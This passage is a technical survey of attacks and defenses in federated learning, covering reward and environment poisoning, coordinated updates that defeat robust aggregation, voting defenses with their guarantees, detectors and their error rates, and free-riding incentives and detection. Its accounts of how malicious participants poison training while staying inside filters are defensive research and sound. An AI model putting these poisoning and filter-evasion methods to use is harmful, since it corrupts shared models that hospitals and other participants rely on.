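Honest agents can diverge by chance even when they face the same task. *CAESAR* (Mak, Fan and colleagues, 2024) trained 20 agents on a line of 11 positions. Each agent started in the middle and stepped left or right until it reached an end. Ten agents received a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left, and the other ten received the opposite rewards. Each agent learned a table of estimated values for every action in every position and sent that table to the server instead of a gradient. To explore, agents chose a random action 10% of the time. In one run, two of the ten agents rewarded for reaching the right end learned much faster than the other eight.

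The server was not told which agents shared an environment and had to infer it from their tables. Every 100 steps, it became more likely to combine two agents' tables if the tables had moved closer together, and less likely otherwise. From step 4,000 of 10,000, this filter almost never combined tables from different environments. But it also gave the two fast learners almost no weight when it combined tables for the other eight. Those eight learned mostly from each other and settled on wrong values. A filter that favors agents that resemble each other can therefore exclude the best ones.

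Because the two environments have opposite rewards, an agent in the first that falsified its records by reversing the sign of every reward would learn exactly as an honest agent in the second does. No such filter could distinguish the two agents by their tables.

Mak and colleagues also tried a performance filter, which let each agent learn only from agents that earned higher returns. They tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. The filter worked well when all agents had the same map or when the holes were in different random places. When one map was much easier than the other, average performance fell to about 0.5 out of 1, below what agents achieved alone, because agents on the hard map copied moves that succeeded on the easy map but led into holes on the hard one. Using both filters together worked in all three cases. However,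 only the agents can observe the returns in their own environments, so a malicious agent could report false returns.

Language-model agents also vary. In *Federated Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained such agents to shop on a simulated website and to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator. They gave each of 100 agents 100 tasks from the same pool, then trained three of the agents alone, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The three reached success rates of 29.7%, 34.4% and 45.3% on household tasks, and between 38.5% and 76.9% on the cleaning tasks among them. The researchers appear to have trained each agent alone only once, so part of the gap may come from randomness in training, but a detector would have to allow for that randomness too.

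Chen and colleagues then increased three kinds of heterogeneity separately:

- **Preference:** agents have different mixes of task types. The researchers produced this by adding random noise to the overall proportions of the types.
- **Coverage:** some agents can draw on many different tasks and others on few, although all practice equally often.
- **Hardness:** agents differ in the share of their tasks that an already trained model could solve.

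The shared model still trained steadily at the most extreme settings, and its success rate generally ended between 50% and 60%. Plain averaging can therefore cope with large differences between honest agents, but these experiments included no malicious agents.

Their setup would also give a detector very little information, because the server sampled only two of the 100 agents in each round. The median of two updates is the same as their mean, and a trimmed mean has nothing to trim. The distance between two updates also cannot show which one is wrong. If ten of the 100 agents were malicious, 19% of rounds would include at least one of them. Over the 70 rounds of training, an agent took part 1.4 times on average, and about 59% of agents would take part once or not at all, so the server would have almost no history to judge them by. Sampling more agents would help detection, but on the household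 tasks two agents per round gave better results than one or four.

### Correct updates from false experience

A malicious agent can do harm without tampering with its update. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from false rewards or observations. They give the example of an attacker who buys a connected device that belongs to a federation and feeds false signals to its sensors. The device's software can then still be genuine.

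If a hospital falsifies its records but computes its update from them correctly, checks on the computation will pass. In the earlier example of a hospital with two patients, the honest weights were +3 for early medication and −3 for late medication. If the hospital records returns of 4 and 6 instead of 8 and 2, the weights become −1 and +1, and the update favors late medication. This update is a third as long as the honest one, so a length limit would not stop it. Anyone who recomputed it from the hospital's records would get the same result. An honest hospital whose patients did slightly better with late medication would send the same update.

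In the experiments, a corrupted agent changed its recorded rewards, within a fixed limit, to mislead training as much as possible. The agents learned with a basic policy gradient method or PPO, on simulated tasks that ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged robot run. They trained for 50 local steps in each of 200 rounds, and the server averaged the results.

A single corrupted agent reduced the performance of federations of three or four agents. With the basic method, the damage was clear on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, but much smaller on InvertedPendulum, a similar task. The damage was greater in PPO federations, whose agents also share a network that estimates future reward. The false rewards corrupt this network too. Random changes to the rewards did little harm to PPO federations, so the damage came from the choice of changes rather than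 from noise alone.

The false rewards could differ only slightly from the true ones. These experiments limited the straight-line distance between the two sequences of rewards to 1. In CartPole, every step earns a reward of 1, so spreading the permitted change evenly over 300 steps would alter each reward by only about 0.06. An error that small could pass for measurement error in many real settings.

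With a limit 100 times as large, a single corrupted agent damaged a federation of 100. With the small limit, a fixed share of corrupted agents was still enough to do damage in CartPole as the federation grew from four agents to 100. Adding agents therefore offers little protection if the same proportion of newcomers is corrupted. In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) extended the comparison to robust federated methods and again found that false rewards consistently reduced performance.

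Ma and colleagues also proposed a defense in which the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and weights it by its average return. In a federation of two agents, this recovered part of the lost performance but left a significant gap, and the defense remained weak on HalfCheetah, the running robot.

The weighting rule, which divides each policy's return by the total, helps explain the gap. If an honest policy has a return of 400 and a corrupted one 100, the corrupted policy still receives a fifth of the weight. The rule also fails when returns are negative. With returns of −200 and −100, the worse policy receives two thirds of the weight. A server could correct this with a different formula, but it would still need a simulator that resembles the agents' environments. For example, a hospital with unusually old patients might honestly submit a policy that does badly on simulated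 patients of average age.

### Coordinated updates that pass a robust filter

Fang and colleagues tested a federation of 30 agents in which nine malicious agents worked together. The malicious agents knew the server's aggregation rule and chose updates that would turn the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would have taken if every agent were honest.

In CartPole, a policy earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, up to 500. With FedPG-BR, which discards gradients too far from the majority, the shared policy scored 500 without an attack and 101.4 with one. By default, the attackers knew every honest agent's update, but when they knew only their own, the score was 242.6. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the attack lowered the score from 219.3 to −33.3 when the server combined updates by taking their median.

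FedPG-BR had withstood the four older attacks in the same comparison, so a filter's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop a new one. The CartPole result does not contradict Fan and colleagues' convergence proof, because the filter's settings allowed a 60% chance that honest gradients fail to cluster, and the proof requires that chance to be at most about 0.04% for a federation of this size.

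Fang and colleagues also tested what they call a heterogeneous environment by adding random noise to each agent's rewards. FedPG-BR scored less than 100 under attack in this environment. The heterogeneity is mild, because the noise averages to zero and all agents still have the same task. The test therefore does not show how the filter would treat honest hospitals with different patients.

### Training several policies and letting them vote

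The defense divides the 30 agents into five groups by a fixed function of their identity numbers, without trying to identify malicious agents. Each group trains its own policy with its own robust rule. When the system has to act, each policy chooses an action and the system takes the majority choice. Under the same attack on CartPole, the five FedPG-BR groups together scored 500.

The defense also worked with 12 malicious agents instead of nine, and with three or seven groups instead of five. Without an attack, it performed about as well as plain averaging over all agents, although each policy had learned from only a fifth of them. But these are simple tasks. If ten hospitals were split into five groups, each policy would learn from only two hospitals' sepsis patients, and it might be much worse than one trained on all ten.

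A theorem states when the vote is certain to survive. Suppose that, without an attack, $v_x$ groups choose the winning action $x$ in a given state and $v_y$ choose the runner-up $y$. The result stays the same as long as the number of malicious agents is at most

$$n'=\left\lfloor\frac{v_x-v_y-\mathbf{1}[y<x]}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbf{1}[y<x]$ is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 otherwise, because the lower-numbered action wins a tie.

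The proof counts the votes that malicious agents can change. Each agent belongs to one group, so $n'$ malicious agents can corrupt at most $n'$ groups. In the worst case, a corrupted group switches its vote from $x$ to $y$, which cuts $x$'s lead over $y$ by two votes. The theorem makes no assumption about how honest agents behave, because it counts any group with a malicious agent as corrupted.

| Vote among five groups without an attack | Malicious agents that cannot change the result |
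|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 |

Even a unanimous vote therefore guarantees protection against only two malicious agents, far fewer than the nine in the experiments. A guarantee against nine would require a unanimous vote among 19 groups, or 18 if the winning action wins ties. Splitting 30 agents into that many groups would leave most groups with only one or two agents, so there would be almost no shared learning.

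The theorem cannot explain why the defense did so well. If nine malicious agents are spread at random over five groups of six, each group has only a 9% chance of containing none, so on average fewer than one of the five groups is free of them. The robust rules within the groups probably account for much of the protection, and the vote can override the groups where those rules fail. The results support this explanation, since the defense remained vulnerable when each group used plain averaging.

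Plain averaging still has the advantage that each group could hide its updates with secure aggregation and keep the guarantee against one or two malicious agents, because the theorem holds for any aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues point out that honest agents that unintentionally mislead their group also count toward the limit of two. A hospital with very unusual patients could be one of them.

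For continuous actions, such as a drug dose, the system uses the geometric median of the policies' choices instead of a vote. With $K$ groups and $n'$ malicious agents, where $n'$ is less than half of $K$, the attack can move the final action by at most

$$\frac{2w\,(K-n')}{K-2n'},$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between one policy's choice and the combined choice before the attack. Suppose that five policies recommend doses within 1 milligram of the combined dose. One malicious agent could then move the dose by at most 2.7 milligrams, and two could move it by at most 6. The guarantee is only useful if the policies agree closely to begin with.

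### Sparse manipulation

*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) tested the voting defense against a different attack. Ten of 30 agents were malicious, two in each of the five groups. These agents did their normal work but steered the policy toward a chosen action in a small share of states, while keeping each update within the range of their own earlier ones. They needed no information about other agents or the server's defenses.

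The table shows the average loss of return over three runs, for a single shared policy and for five voting policies. A negative loss means the attacked federation did better than the clean one. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a jointed arm above a line, and returns range from −500 to 0. In LunarLander, a return of 200 counts as success.

| Rule | LunarLander, single | LunarLander, voting | Acrobot, single | Acrobot, voting | CartPole, single | CartPole, voting |
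|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −57 | 80 | 351 | 121 | 2 | 3 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 | 219 | 71 | 195 | 114 | 111 |
| Median | 434 | 176 | 285 | 151 | 43 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 174 | 313 | 324 | 6 | 66 |

Voting did not prevent serious damage in LunarLander or Acrobot. With five FedPG-BR groups, the three clean LunarLander runs scored 228.6, 211.9 and 245.4, while the attacked runs scored 80.5, 74.4 and −125.2. This is consistent with the voting theorem, because all five groups contained malicious agents.

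In this LunarLander setting, the malicious agents lowered the federation's score by an average of 219 points when they targeted about 6% of steps, but by only 27 points when they targeted every step. The amount of tampering in an agent's trajectories is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

The attack also failed in several cases. With a single policy and plain averaging, all three attacked LunarLander runs scored higher than the matching runs without the attack. CartPole scores fell by almost nothing under plain averaging, and by only 9 points with voting and a median. The largest CartPole losses came with FedPG-BR, but even those varied widely, with the three voting runs losing 139.5, 0 and 192.4 points.

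Zheng and Chen also tried a continuous-control version of LunarLander, where their method could not reliably pick out a small set of states. Two of three runs scored higher with one variant of the attack than without it. Another variant lowered the score by about 82 points in two runs and raised it by 34 in the third. With only three runs per setting, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

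Plain averaging lost the least in five of the table's six columns. This may be because malicious agents that stay within the range of honest values can move a median further than an average. For example, if 20 honest agents' values for one parameter follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and ten malicious agents all send 1, the average moves to 0.33 but the median moves to about 0.67. The median moves that far because it must have 15 of the 30 values below it, and all 15 are honest agents' values. Robust rules still protect against very large updates, which can shift a plain average without limit.

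The settings also put the trimmed mean at a disadvantage, because it dropped only half as many values at each end as there were malicious agents. It dropped one value at each end in groups with two malicious agents, and five at each end when ten of all 30 agents were malicious.

### Two detectors and their errors

Zheng and Chen then tested two detectors on LunarLander, using criteria they had fixed in advance. To pass, a detector had to keep both the median and the largest loss over three runs below 49.7 points, a limit they set at three standard deviations. With the detector on and no attack, training also had to retain at least 90% of its normal return, to limit the harm from rejecting honest updates.

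The first detector scores each update by comparing its direction with the median of all updates in the same round. It rejected only 31.5% to 33.0% of malicious updates in each round, so nearly seven of the ten malicious agents still influenced the policy. Malicious agents had a higher average score than honest agents (0.586 versus 0.215), but a difference in averages is not enough to classify individual updates if the scores overlap.

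The second detector accumulates evidence against each agent over many rounds, so a small, persistent bias can be detected. This raised the rejection rate for malicious updates to between 97.5% and 98.5%.

| Detector | Malicious updates rejected | Median loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 148.2 | 370.6 |
| Direction in each round | 31.5–33.0% | 89.6 | 153.6 |
| Evidence over many rounds | 97.5–98.5% | 38.2 | 82.3 |

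The second detector stopped nearly all of the ten malicious updates in each round, but it also rejected 22.7% to 31.8% of honest updates, or about 4.5 to 6.4 of the 20 sent per round. It met the target for the median loss but not for the largest loss. It also failed the test without an attack, where training reached only 88.6% of its normal return. Rejecting honest updates may therefore have caused some of the damage that remained under attack.

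With fewer malicious agents, a larger share of the rejected updates would be honest. If one agent in 30 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would reject between 6.5 and 9 honest updates for each malicious one. An operator who excluded or penalized every flagged agent would mostly punish honest participants. Giving flagged updates less weight instead would reduce that harm but let more of the attack through.

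These detection rates may also be optimistic, because the malicious agents did not know about either detector and did not try to avoid them. An attacker who knew that the server was accumulating evidence could attack less often or less consistently, though this would do less damage. Zheng and Chen did not test the detectors against such attackers, or on honest agents in different environments.

The second detector also depends on the server linking an agent's updates from one round to the next. It would accumulate little in a federation like that of Chen and colleagues, where most agents take part at most once.

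### Monitoring behavior instead of updates

Zheng and Chen conclude that checking the consistency of updates is not enough and recommend also monitoring behavior in trajectories. A monitor could check whether an agent repeatedly changes how it acts in the same state, or whether the states it visits shift from round to round. But agents in a federation keep their trajectories private, and even if they shared them for an audit, a malicious agent could supply false ones.

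A server with a simulator could generate its own trajectories by running each agent's submitted policy, as in the defense of Ma and colleagues. This requires access to individual updates, so secure aggregation would prevent it. The method would also miss problems that occur only in states the simulator never reaches.

With the voting defense, how often the groups' policies disagree is another signal that needs no trajectories from agents. Zheng and Chen recorded this for one set of LunarLander policies at the end of training. The two most popular actions tied in 7.9% of decisions without the attack and 38.0% with it.

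One of these ties contributed to a crash. The spacecraft was descending and needed to slow down. Two policies voted to fire the main engine, two voted to do nothing and one voted to fire a side engine. The tie-breaking rule resulted in doing nothing, and the spacecraft later tipped over and crashed.

A server could measure such disagreement in a simulator, or while the policies are in use, without seeing any single agent's update. Zheng and Chen did not test disagreement as a detector, so its false positive rate is unknown. Groups of honest hospitals with different patients would also disagree more often, and a rise in ties would not show which agents caused it.

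## Low-effort participation: models of incentives and detection experiments

Filters designed to catch attackers often miss free-riders, which want the shared policy to succeed. Free-riders tend to send updates that are small or close to those of the other agents. FedPG-BR, for example, can accept all-zero updates indefinitely.

### What an agent saves by doing less

In reinforcement learning, much of an agent's effort goes into interacting with its environment. A robot spends time and energy on every run, and its parts wear out. A hospital has to follow the recommended treatments and record every hour of each stay. An agent can avoid some of this effort by recording fewer trajectories than the protocol requires, or by reusing old ones.

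Suppose the protocol asks ten hospitals for 100 trajectories each, and one of them records only ten. If a single trajectory's gradient has variance $v$, an honest update has variance $v/100$ and the low-effort update has variance $v/10$. The plain average of the updates then has variance $0.0019\,v$, almost twice the $0.001\,v$ of a fully honest round. The hospital would do less harm by sending zero, which would shrink the average by a tenth but leave a variance of only about $0.0011\,v$ after correcting for the shrinkage.

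The server could avoid most of this damage by weighting each update by its number of trajectories, but it would have to rely on each hospital to report that number truthfully. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) uses an unweighted average for this reason.

A distance filter is unlikely to detect the missing work. In the earlier FedPG-BR example, the server accepted gradients up to $0.87\,\sigma$ from the central gradient, where $\sigma$ bounds the distance between a single trajectory's gradient and the true gradient. An average of ten trajectories typically lies within $0.32\,\sigma$ of the true gradient.

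Reusing old trajectories biases the gradient and also repeats the same chance events. An honest hospital that samples 100 new patients each round has drawn on 1,600 after 16 rounds, while one that keeps resubmitting its first 100 has a random error about four times as large. Reuse can also be legitimate. DQN stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so a protocol has to specify how much fresh interaction it requires.

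### Why agents hold back when effort is hidden

Economists studied free-riding before federated learning existed. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed how it arises when several people work toward a joint result.

Suppose two hospitals put efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$ into a policy worth $e_1+e_2$ in total, and each hospital's patients receive half of that value. Effort costs a hospital $e_i^2/2$. Hospital 1's net benefit is

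$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}-\frac{e_1^2}{2}.$$

The total net benefit is highest when both hospitals choose an effort of 1, which leaves each with $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. But if only hospital 1 cuts its effort to 0.5, its net benefit rises to 0.625, because it saves 0.375 in costs and loses only 0.25 in value. Hospital 2 has the same incentive. When both choose 0.5, each ends up with 0.375, less than the 0.5 each would get if both chose 1.

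Dividing the value differently does not help. A hospital chooses the best effort only if it receives the full value of each extra unit of work, and two hospitals cannot both receive all of it unless someone else adds money. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this argument covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with the result, and gives a separate proof for the others.

Holmstrom's solution brings in an outside party that can run a scheme whose payments do not balance. For example, each hospital could leave a deposit of 0.2 with the server, which returns it only if the policy is worth at least 2. If a hospital expects the other to work fully, cutting its own effort to 0.5 now yields $0.625-0.2=0.425$, so it does better by working fully too. But if each expects the other's effort to be 0.5, neither gains by making up the whole shortfall alone, so low effort also remains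 stable.

This scheme works with secure aggregation because the server only has to measure the quality of the finished policy, for which it needs a simulator or test patients. But honest hospitals lose their deposits whenever training falls short by chance or because one agent sabotaged it. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that schemes like Holmstrom's do not generally produce the best effort when agents dislike risk. Rasmusen also finds that punishing all agents but one after a poor result can work in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money within the group. Hospitals would probably be reluctant to sign such a contract.

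### Giving better models to larger contributors

A federation can also use the model itself as the reward. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, study agents that want an accurate model but pay a cost $c$ for each data point. In one of their examples, an agent with $m$ data points has a net benefit of

$$u(m)=a_{\text{opt}}-2\sqrt{k/m}-c\,m ,$$

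where $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best achievable accuracy and $k$ measures the difficulty of the task. Treat each trajectory as one data point, and let $a_{\text{opt}}=0.95$, $k=1$ and $c=0.001$. A hospital working alone then records 100 trajectories. It reaches an accuracy of 0.75 at a cost of 0.10, for a net benefit of 0.65. Further trajectories would cost more than they add.

Suppose ten such hospitals share everything, and one has slightly lower costs than the rest. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that only the agent with the lowest costs contributes at equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own contribution. That hospital records its usual 100 trajectories. The other nine record none, because the model they receive is already good enough that another trajectory is not worth its cost. The federation therefore has no more data than one hospital alone, and its accuracy stays at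 0.75. If all ten had recorded 100 trajectories, the accuracy would have been 0.89.

The proposed remedy, accuracy shaping, ties the quality of each agent's model to its contribution. A hospital that contributes up to 100 trajectories receives a model no better than it could have trained alone. Beyond that, each additional trajectory earns the hospital accuracy worth slightly more than the cost of contributing it, until the hospital receives the full shared model. In the example, each hospital contributes about 261 trajectories and the accuracy rises to 0.91. The hospitals' net benefit stays at 0.65 because the extra work costs them as much as the extra accuracy is worth to them, so the gain goes to the people the model serves.

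For this to work, the server must know how much each agent contributed. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that agents send their data to the server, and note that a private version would need a way to verify data and exclude fakes. With secure aggregation, the server could still send one hospital a worse policy than the others, but it would have to choose that hospital based on unverified claims.

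Penalizing low contributors with a degraded model is harder in reinforcement learning, because agents need the current policy to collect useful trajectories. If the server sends a low contributor a degraded policy during training, that agent's trajectories come from the wrong policy. If the server waits until the end to degrade the policy, the agent already has one from the previous round. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, propose a compromise in which agents with higher contribution scores receive the latest model more often.

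*Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) shows that an agent free-rides at equilibrium if another agent's more diverse data already cover its own. By the same reasoning, a hospital with typical patients has the most to gain from free-riding, and one with unusual patients can't rely on the others' data. A detector that flags unusual updates might therefore single out the hospitals with the strongest reason to train properly.

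Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, account for such differences. They prove that without coordination, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily more expensive than cooperation. Their mechanism assigns each agent a contribution and pays it exactly what its samples cost, so agents gain nothing by acting strategically. This mechanism also depends on knowing how many samples each agent supplied.

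### Penalties and truthful reports of cost

Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, combine a penalty for using too little data with a contest that rewards agents for reporting their true costs. They write an agent's total loss as

$$\ell(m)=\frac{A}{m+M}+c\,m ,$$

where $m$ is the amount of data the agent uses, $M$ is the amount the others use, and $A$ depends on the learning problem. With $A=10$ and $c=0.001$, a hospital alone would use 100 trajectories and have a loss of 0.2. If the other hospitals supply 900, adding its own 100 gives it a loss of 0.11, but adding nothing gives it a loss of only 0.011.

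In FACT, an agent's penalty grows as it uses fewer trajectories than it would have used alone. If a hospital uses one fewer than that number, it saves a net 0.00099 before the penalty, but its penalty rises by the same amount, so it has no reason to do less.

A hospital could still lie about its costs. If it reported a cost of 0.004 per trajectory instead of 0.001, the server would expect only 50 trajectories. FACT therefore has each agent pay its estimated gain from the federation in advance. The server then sorts the agents into random groups of three. In each group, the agent with the middle reported cost receives three times the average of the other agents' payments, and the other two end up as well off as if they had trained alone.

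The chance of winning with a reported cost $c$ is $2F(c)\,(1-F(c))$, where $F(c)$ is the share of agents that report a lower cost. This chance is 50% for the median cost and 32% for a cost higher than 80% of the others. Bornstein and colleagues assume that agents know nothing about each other's costs, so each considers its own cost equally likely to be above or below any other. Under that belief, an agent has the best chance of winning if it reports its true cost.

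Real hospitals may know more than this. One that knows its costs are unusually low could improve its chances by reporting a higher cost, which would also reduce the amount of data the server expects from it. The experiments do not test this case, because they draw the competing costs from a bell curve centered on each agent's own true cost. When ten agents trained a model to diagnose skin lesions, FACT reduced the average loss by nearly 66% compared with training alone.

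Another limitation of FACT is that it gives agents a reason to report their costs truthfully but does not check how much data they use. A hospital could report its true cost, claim 100 trajectories and record none, and the penalty formula would treat it the same as a hospital that had recorded all 100. Secure aggregation would make the false claim harder to challenge, but even a server that sees every update cannot directly count the trajectories used to produce it.

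*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) likewise measures contributions by dataset size and does not model the quality of individual samples. Other schemes try to score the work itself. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) attributes free-riding to rewards based on the shared model's accuracy and instead pays agents according to a scoring function. Such scores can be unreliable. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer and Fiz (2024) examined a common score that averages how much an agent adds to different groups of participants, and found that rewards shifted when the server used a different rule to combine updates.

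### Why training can succeed with free-riders present

A server may not be able to detect free-riding from its effect on the shared model, because that effect can disappear by the end of training. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021) compare a supervised learning federation that includes free-riders with one that has only the honest agents. They prove that the expected difference between the two shared models shrinks to zero.

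A model with one parameter shows why. Suppose each round of honest training halves the distance between that parameter and its best value, while free-riders return the parameter unchanged. If free-riders have a share $q$ of the weight in the average, each round multiplies the remaining distance by

$$0.5\,(1-q)+q .$$

| Free-riders' share of the weight | Distance left after one round | Rounds until 1% is left |
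|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 7 |
| 15% | 57.5% | 9 |
| 50% | 75% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 90 |

The free-riders slow the parameter's convergence without changing the value it converges to. The proof assumes that honest training would converge and that each agent's loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its minimum. Random variation in the final model can grow with the amount of data the free-riders claim to have, since the server weights the average by those claims.

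In the experiments, five honest agents trained models to recognize images or to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. On the Shakespeare task, five free-riders slowed training slightly. With 45 free-riders, training became extremely slow and did not finish within the planned number of rounds. The model's accuracy still stayed within the range of 30 honest training runs with different starting points, so a server that monitored only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that nine in ten participants had contributed nothing.

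If the server sees each update, it can easily catch an agent that returns the model unchanged. Fraboni and colleagues show that training still converges when free-riders disguise their updates with small random changes. Outlier filters are a poor defense because these updates are designed to stay close to the shared model.

The convergence proof assumes fixed datasets, so it does not directly cover reinforcement learning. If fewer agents explore, the federation may never discover a good treatment and may settle on a worse policy. Slow training can itself harm patients, because they receive the unfinished policy's treatments in the meantime.

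### An early anomaly detector

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were among the first to study such fake updates. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits in a federation of 100 agents. To detect free-riders, they first tried a standard anomaly detector called an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, usually with larger errors for unusual inputs. In one test, the free-rider's update had the smallest error of all 100, probably because its values varied so little that they were easy to reconstruct.

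Their own detector, STD-DAGMM, estimates how typical an update is, based on its compressed form, its reconstruction errors and the standard deviation of its entries. It separated a single free-rider from the 99 honest agents for every type of fake update they tried. But no threshold completely separated 20 free-riders of the most sophisticated type from the honest agents, and performance fell further as the proportion of free-riders rose.

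One version of training with central differential privacy made free-riders easier to detect because agents took part only in randomly chosen rounds. Free-riders that imitated recent changes in the shared model had missed several rounds, so their fake updates were too large, and the detector found all 20 free-riders. But the server still saw every individual update, and Lin, Du and Liu warn that secure aggregation could make detection difficult. They also assumed that a free-rider does no honest work.

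### Agents that work honestly and then stop

Nakamura studied agents that train honestly at first and stop later, which an organization might do if its budget or priorities change. The work builds on an earlier detection method in which each agent uploads a matrix of counts along with its update. After every local training step, the agent adds one to the count for each weight in the network's second-to-last layer that changed by more than the layer's average. Honest training produces a varied pattern of counts that is difficult to fake without training.

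The earlier detector adds up these matrices over all rounds, so an agent's honest rounds can hide its later free-riding. Nakamura had 30% of agents stop working after two honest rounds. On handwritten digits, with similar data for every agent, the detector's F1 score was between 0.20 and 0.41 for the four existing types of fake update. Using only the current round improved detection in many cases but still missed most agents that copied recent changes in the shared model.

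The new detector, S2-WEF, takes advantage of the fact that the server also has the old shared models. In each round it works as follows:

1. The server uses the two latest shared models to calculate the matrix that a copying agent would be likely to send.
2. It scores each agent's matrix by its similarity to this simulated one, and separately by how much it differs from the other agents' matrices.
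3. It uses both scores to look for two clearly separate groups. If there are none, it flags nobody.
4. Otherwise, it flags the more unusual group, provided that at least half of its members exceed a threshold for one of the scores.

The main experiments used three image datasets and one dataset of personal income records. One of ten agents stopped working after two rounds. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and type of fake update. The lowest average was 0.86, on income data that differed between agents. It came from five runs, and in one of them an honest agent's matrix happened to resemble the simulated one.

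The table compares F1 scores for detecting free-riders that copied recent changes in the shared model. The middle column shows scores for the earlier matrix detector, using only the current round.

| Dataset | STD-DAGMM | Earlier matrix detector | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, similar data | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Income, similar data | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
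| CIFAR-10, different data | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, different data | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The comparison may understate how well STD-DAGMM performs. The method must be trained on honest updates, and Nakamura trained it on one division of the data among agents and tested it on another.

S2-WEF raised more false alarms when there were no free-riders. In a fully honest federation, it flagged 8.8% of agents per round on the income data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, or about one honest agent per round in a federation of ten. With one free-rider present on CIFAR-10, its precision of 96.4% implies that it flagged only about 0.4% of honest agents. The difference arises partly because one threshold always lies just below the highest score, so at least one agent exceeds it even if all are honest. Only the search for separate groups can then prevent a false alarm.

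These errors did little harm in the experiments, because the server left flagged agents out of the average only for that round and still sent them the new model. Without free-riders, average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same error rate would be a serious problem if flagged hospitals lost their payment or membership.

S2-WEF also requires agents to disclose more. Each matrix shows which parts of the network changed most often during an agent's private training, and Nakamura did not measure what this reveals about the data. The detection scores use only the matrices and old shared models, so a federation could in principle hide the updates and collect the matrices openly, but it could not then verify that each matrix belonged to the corresponding hidden update. Nakamura also warns that an agent could use its honest rounds to learn how to fake convincing matrices,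 and suggests choosing the layer at random to make this harder.

### What may not carry over to reinforcement learning

No published experiment appears to have measured free-riding in a reinforcement learning federation. The detection results above and those for FRIDA all come from supervised learning. The closest evidence comes from Lin, Xu and colleagues, who scored the contributions of five agents playing Atari games by how well each agent's updates aligned with those of the others. All the agents were honest, but some received noisy observations or rewards.

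In five of six settings, agents with less noise received better policies during training, as intended, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.98. In the sixth, Space Invaders with noisy images, the correlation was +0.28, so noisier agents tended to receive better policies, though three runs are too few to be sure.

Two further tests on the game Breakout show how hard it is to measure effort. The agent with the smallest memory of past steps had the highest score, probably because a large memory buries the important moments among trivial ones. The score of an agent that never explored also rose over time because it could exploit what the others had discovered, so this kind of score can reward an agent for leaving exploration to others.

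The method also stops scoring agents before training ends and uses the final scores to decide who receives the latest policy most often. An agent could work honestly during the scoring phase, which was about a fifth as long as the phase that followed, and then stop without losing its priority for receiving the policy.

Partial effort is another gap in the evidence. In the experiments of Lin, Du and Liu and of Nakamura, free-riders did no training while they were cheating, whereas a hospital might record ten trajectories instead of 100. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) comes closer to this case. One of five agents duplicated a very small dataset until it looked as large as the others', much as a reinforcement learning agent might reuse old trajectories. Simple thresholds on contribution scores worked well overall, but they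 caught fewer free-riders early in training and sometimes flagged honest agents. The agents were doing supervised learning, where reusing examples is legitimate, so the result does not show whether a server could recognize trajectories from an earlier policy.

S2-WEF would also lose information in the hospital example. Its matrices are informative because agents train for many local steps, which gives honest agents a wide range of counts. A hospital that computes one policy gradient per round takes only one step, so every count would be 0 or 1. Fake matrices based on a single change also contain only two values, so the server would have to tell them from honest ones by which weights changed.

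## Experiments on identifying agents when updates are hidden or noised

Free-rider detectors such as S2-WEF need either each agent's update or a matrix that describes its training. Secure aggregation gives the server only a sum, and by the equal-sums argument the server cannot tell from one sum which agent caused a problem. Researchers have worked around this by giving the server several different sums or by asking agents to evaluate one another. Almost all of their experiments train image classifiers.

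### Group testing with overlapping sums

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing, a method from medicine, to federated learning. In medical group testing, a laboratory mixes samples from several people, and one negative result clears them all. In FedGT, the server places the agents in overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so it sees one sum per group. It tests the model that each sum produces, works out which agents are probably malicious and continues training without them.

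Suppose five hospitals form three groups:

| Group | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 4, 5 |

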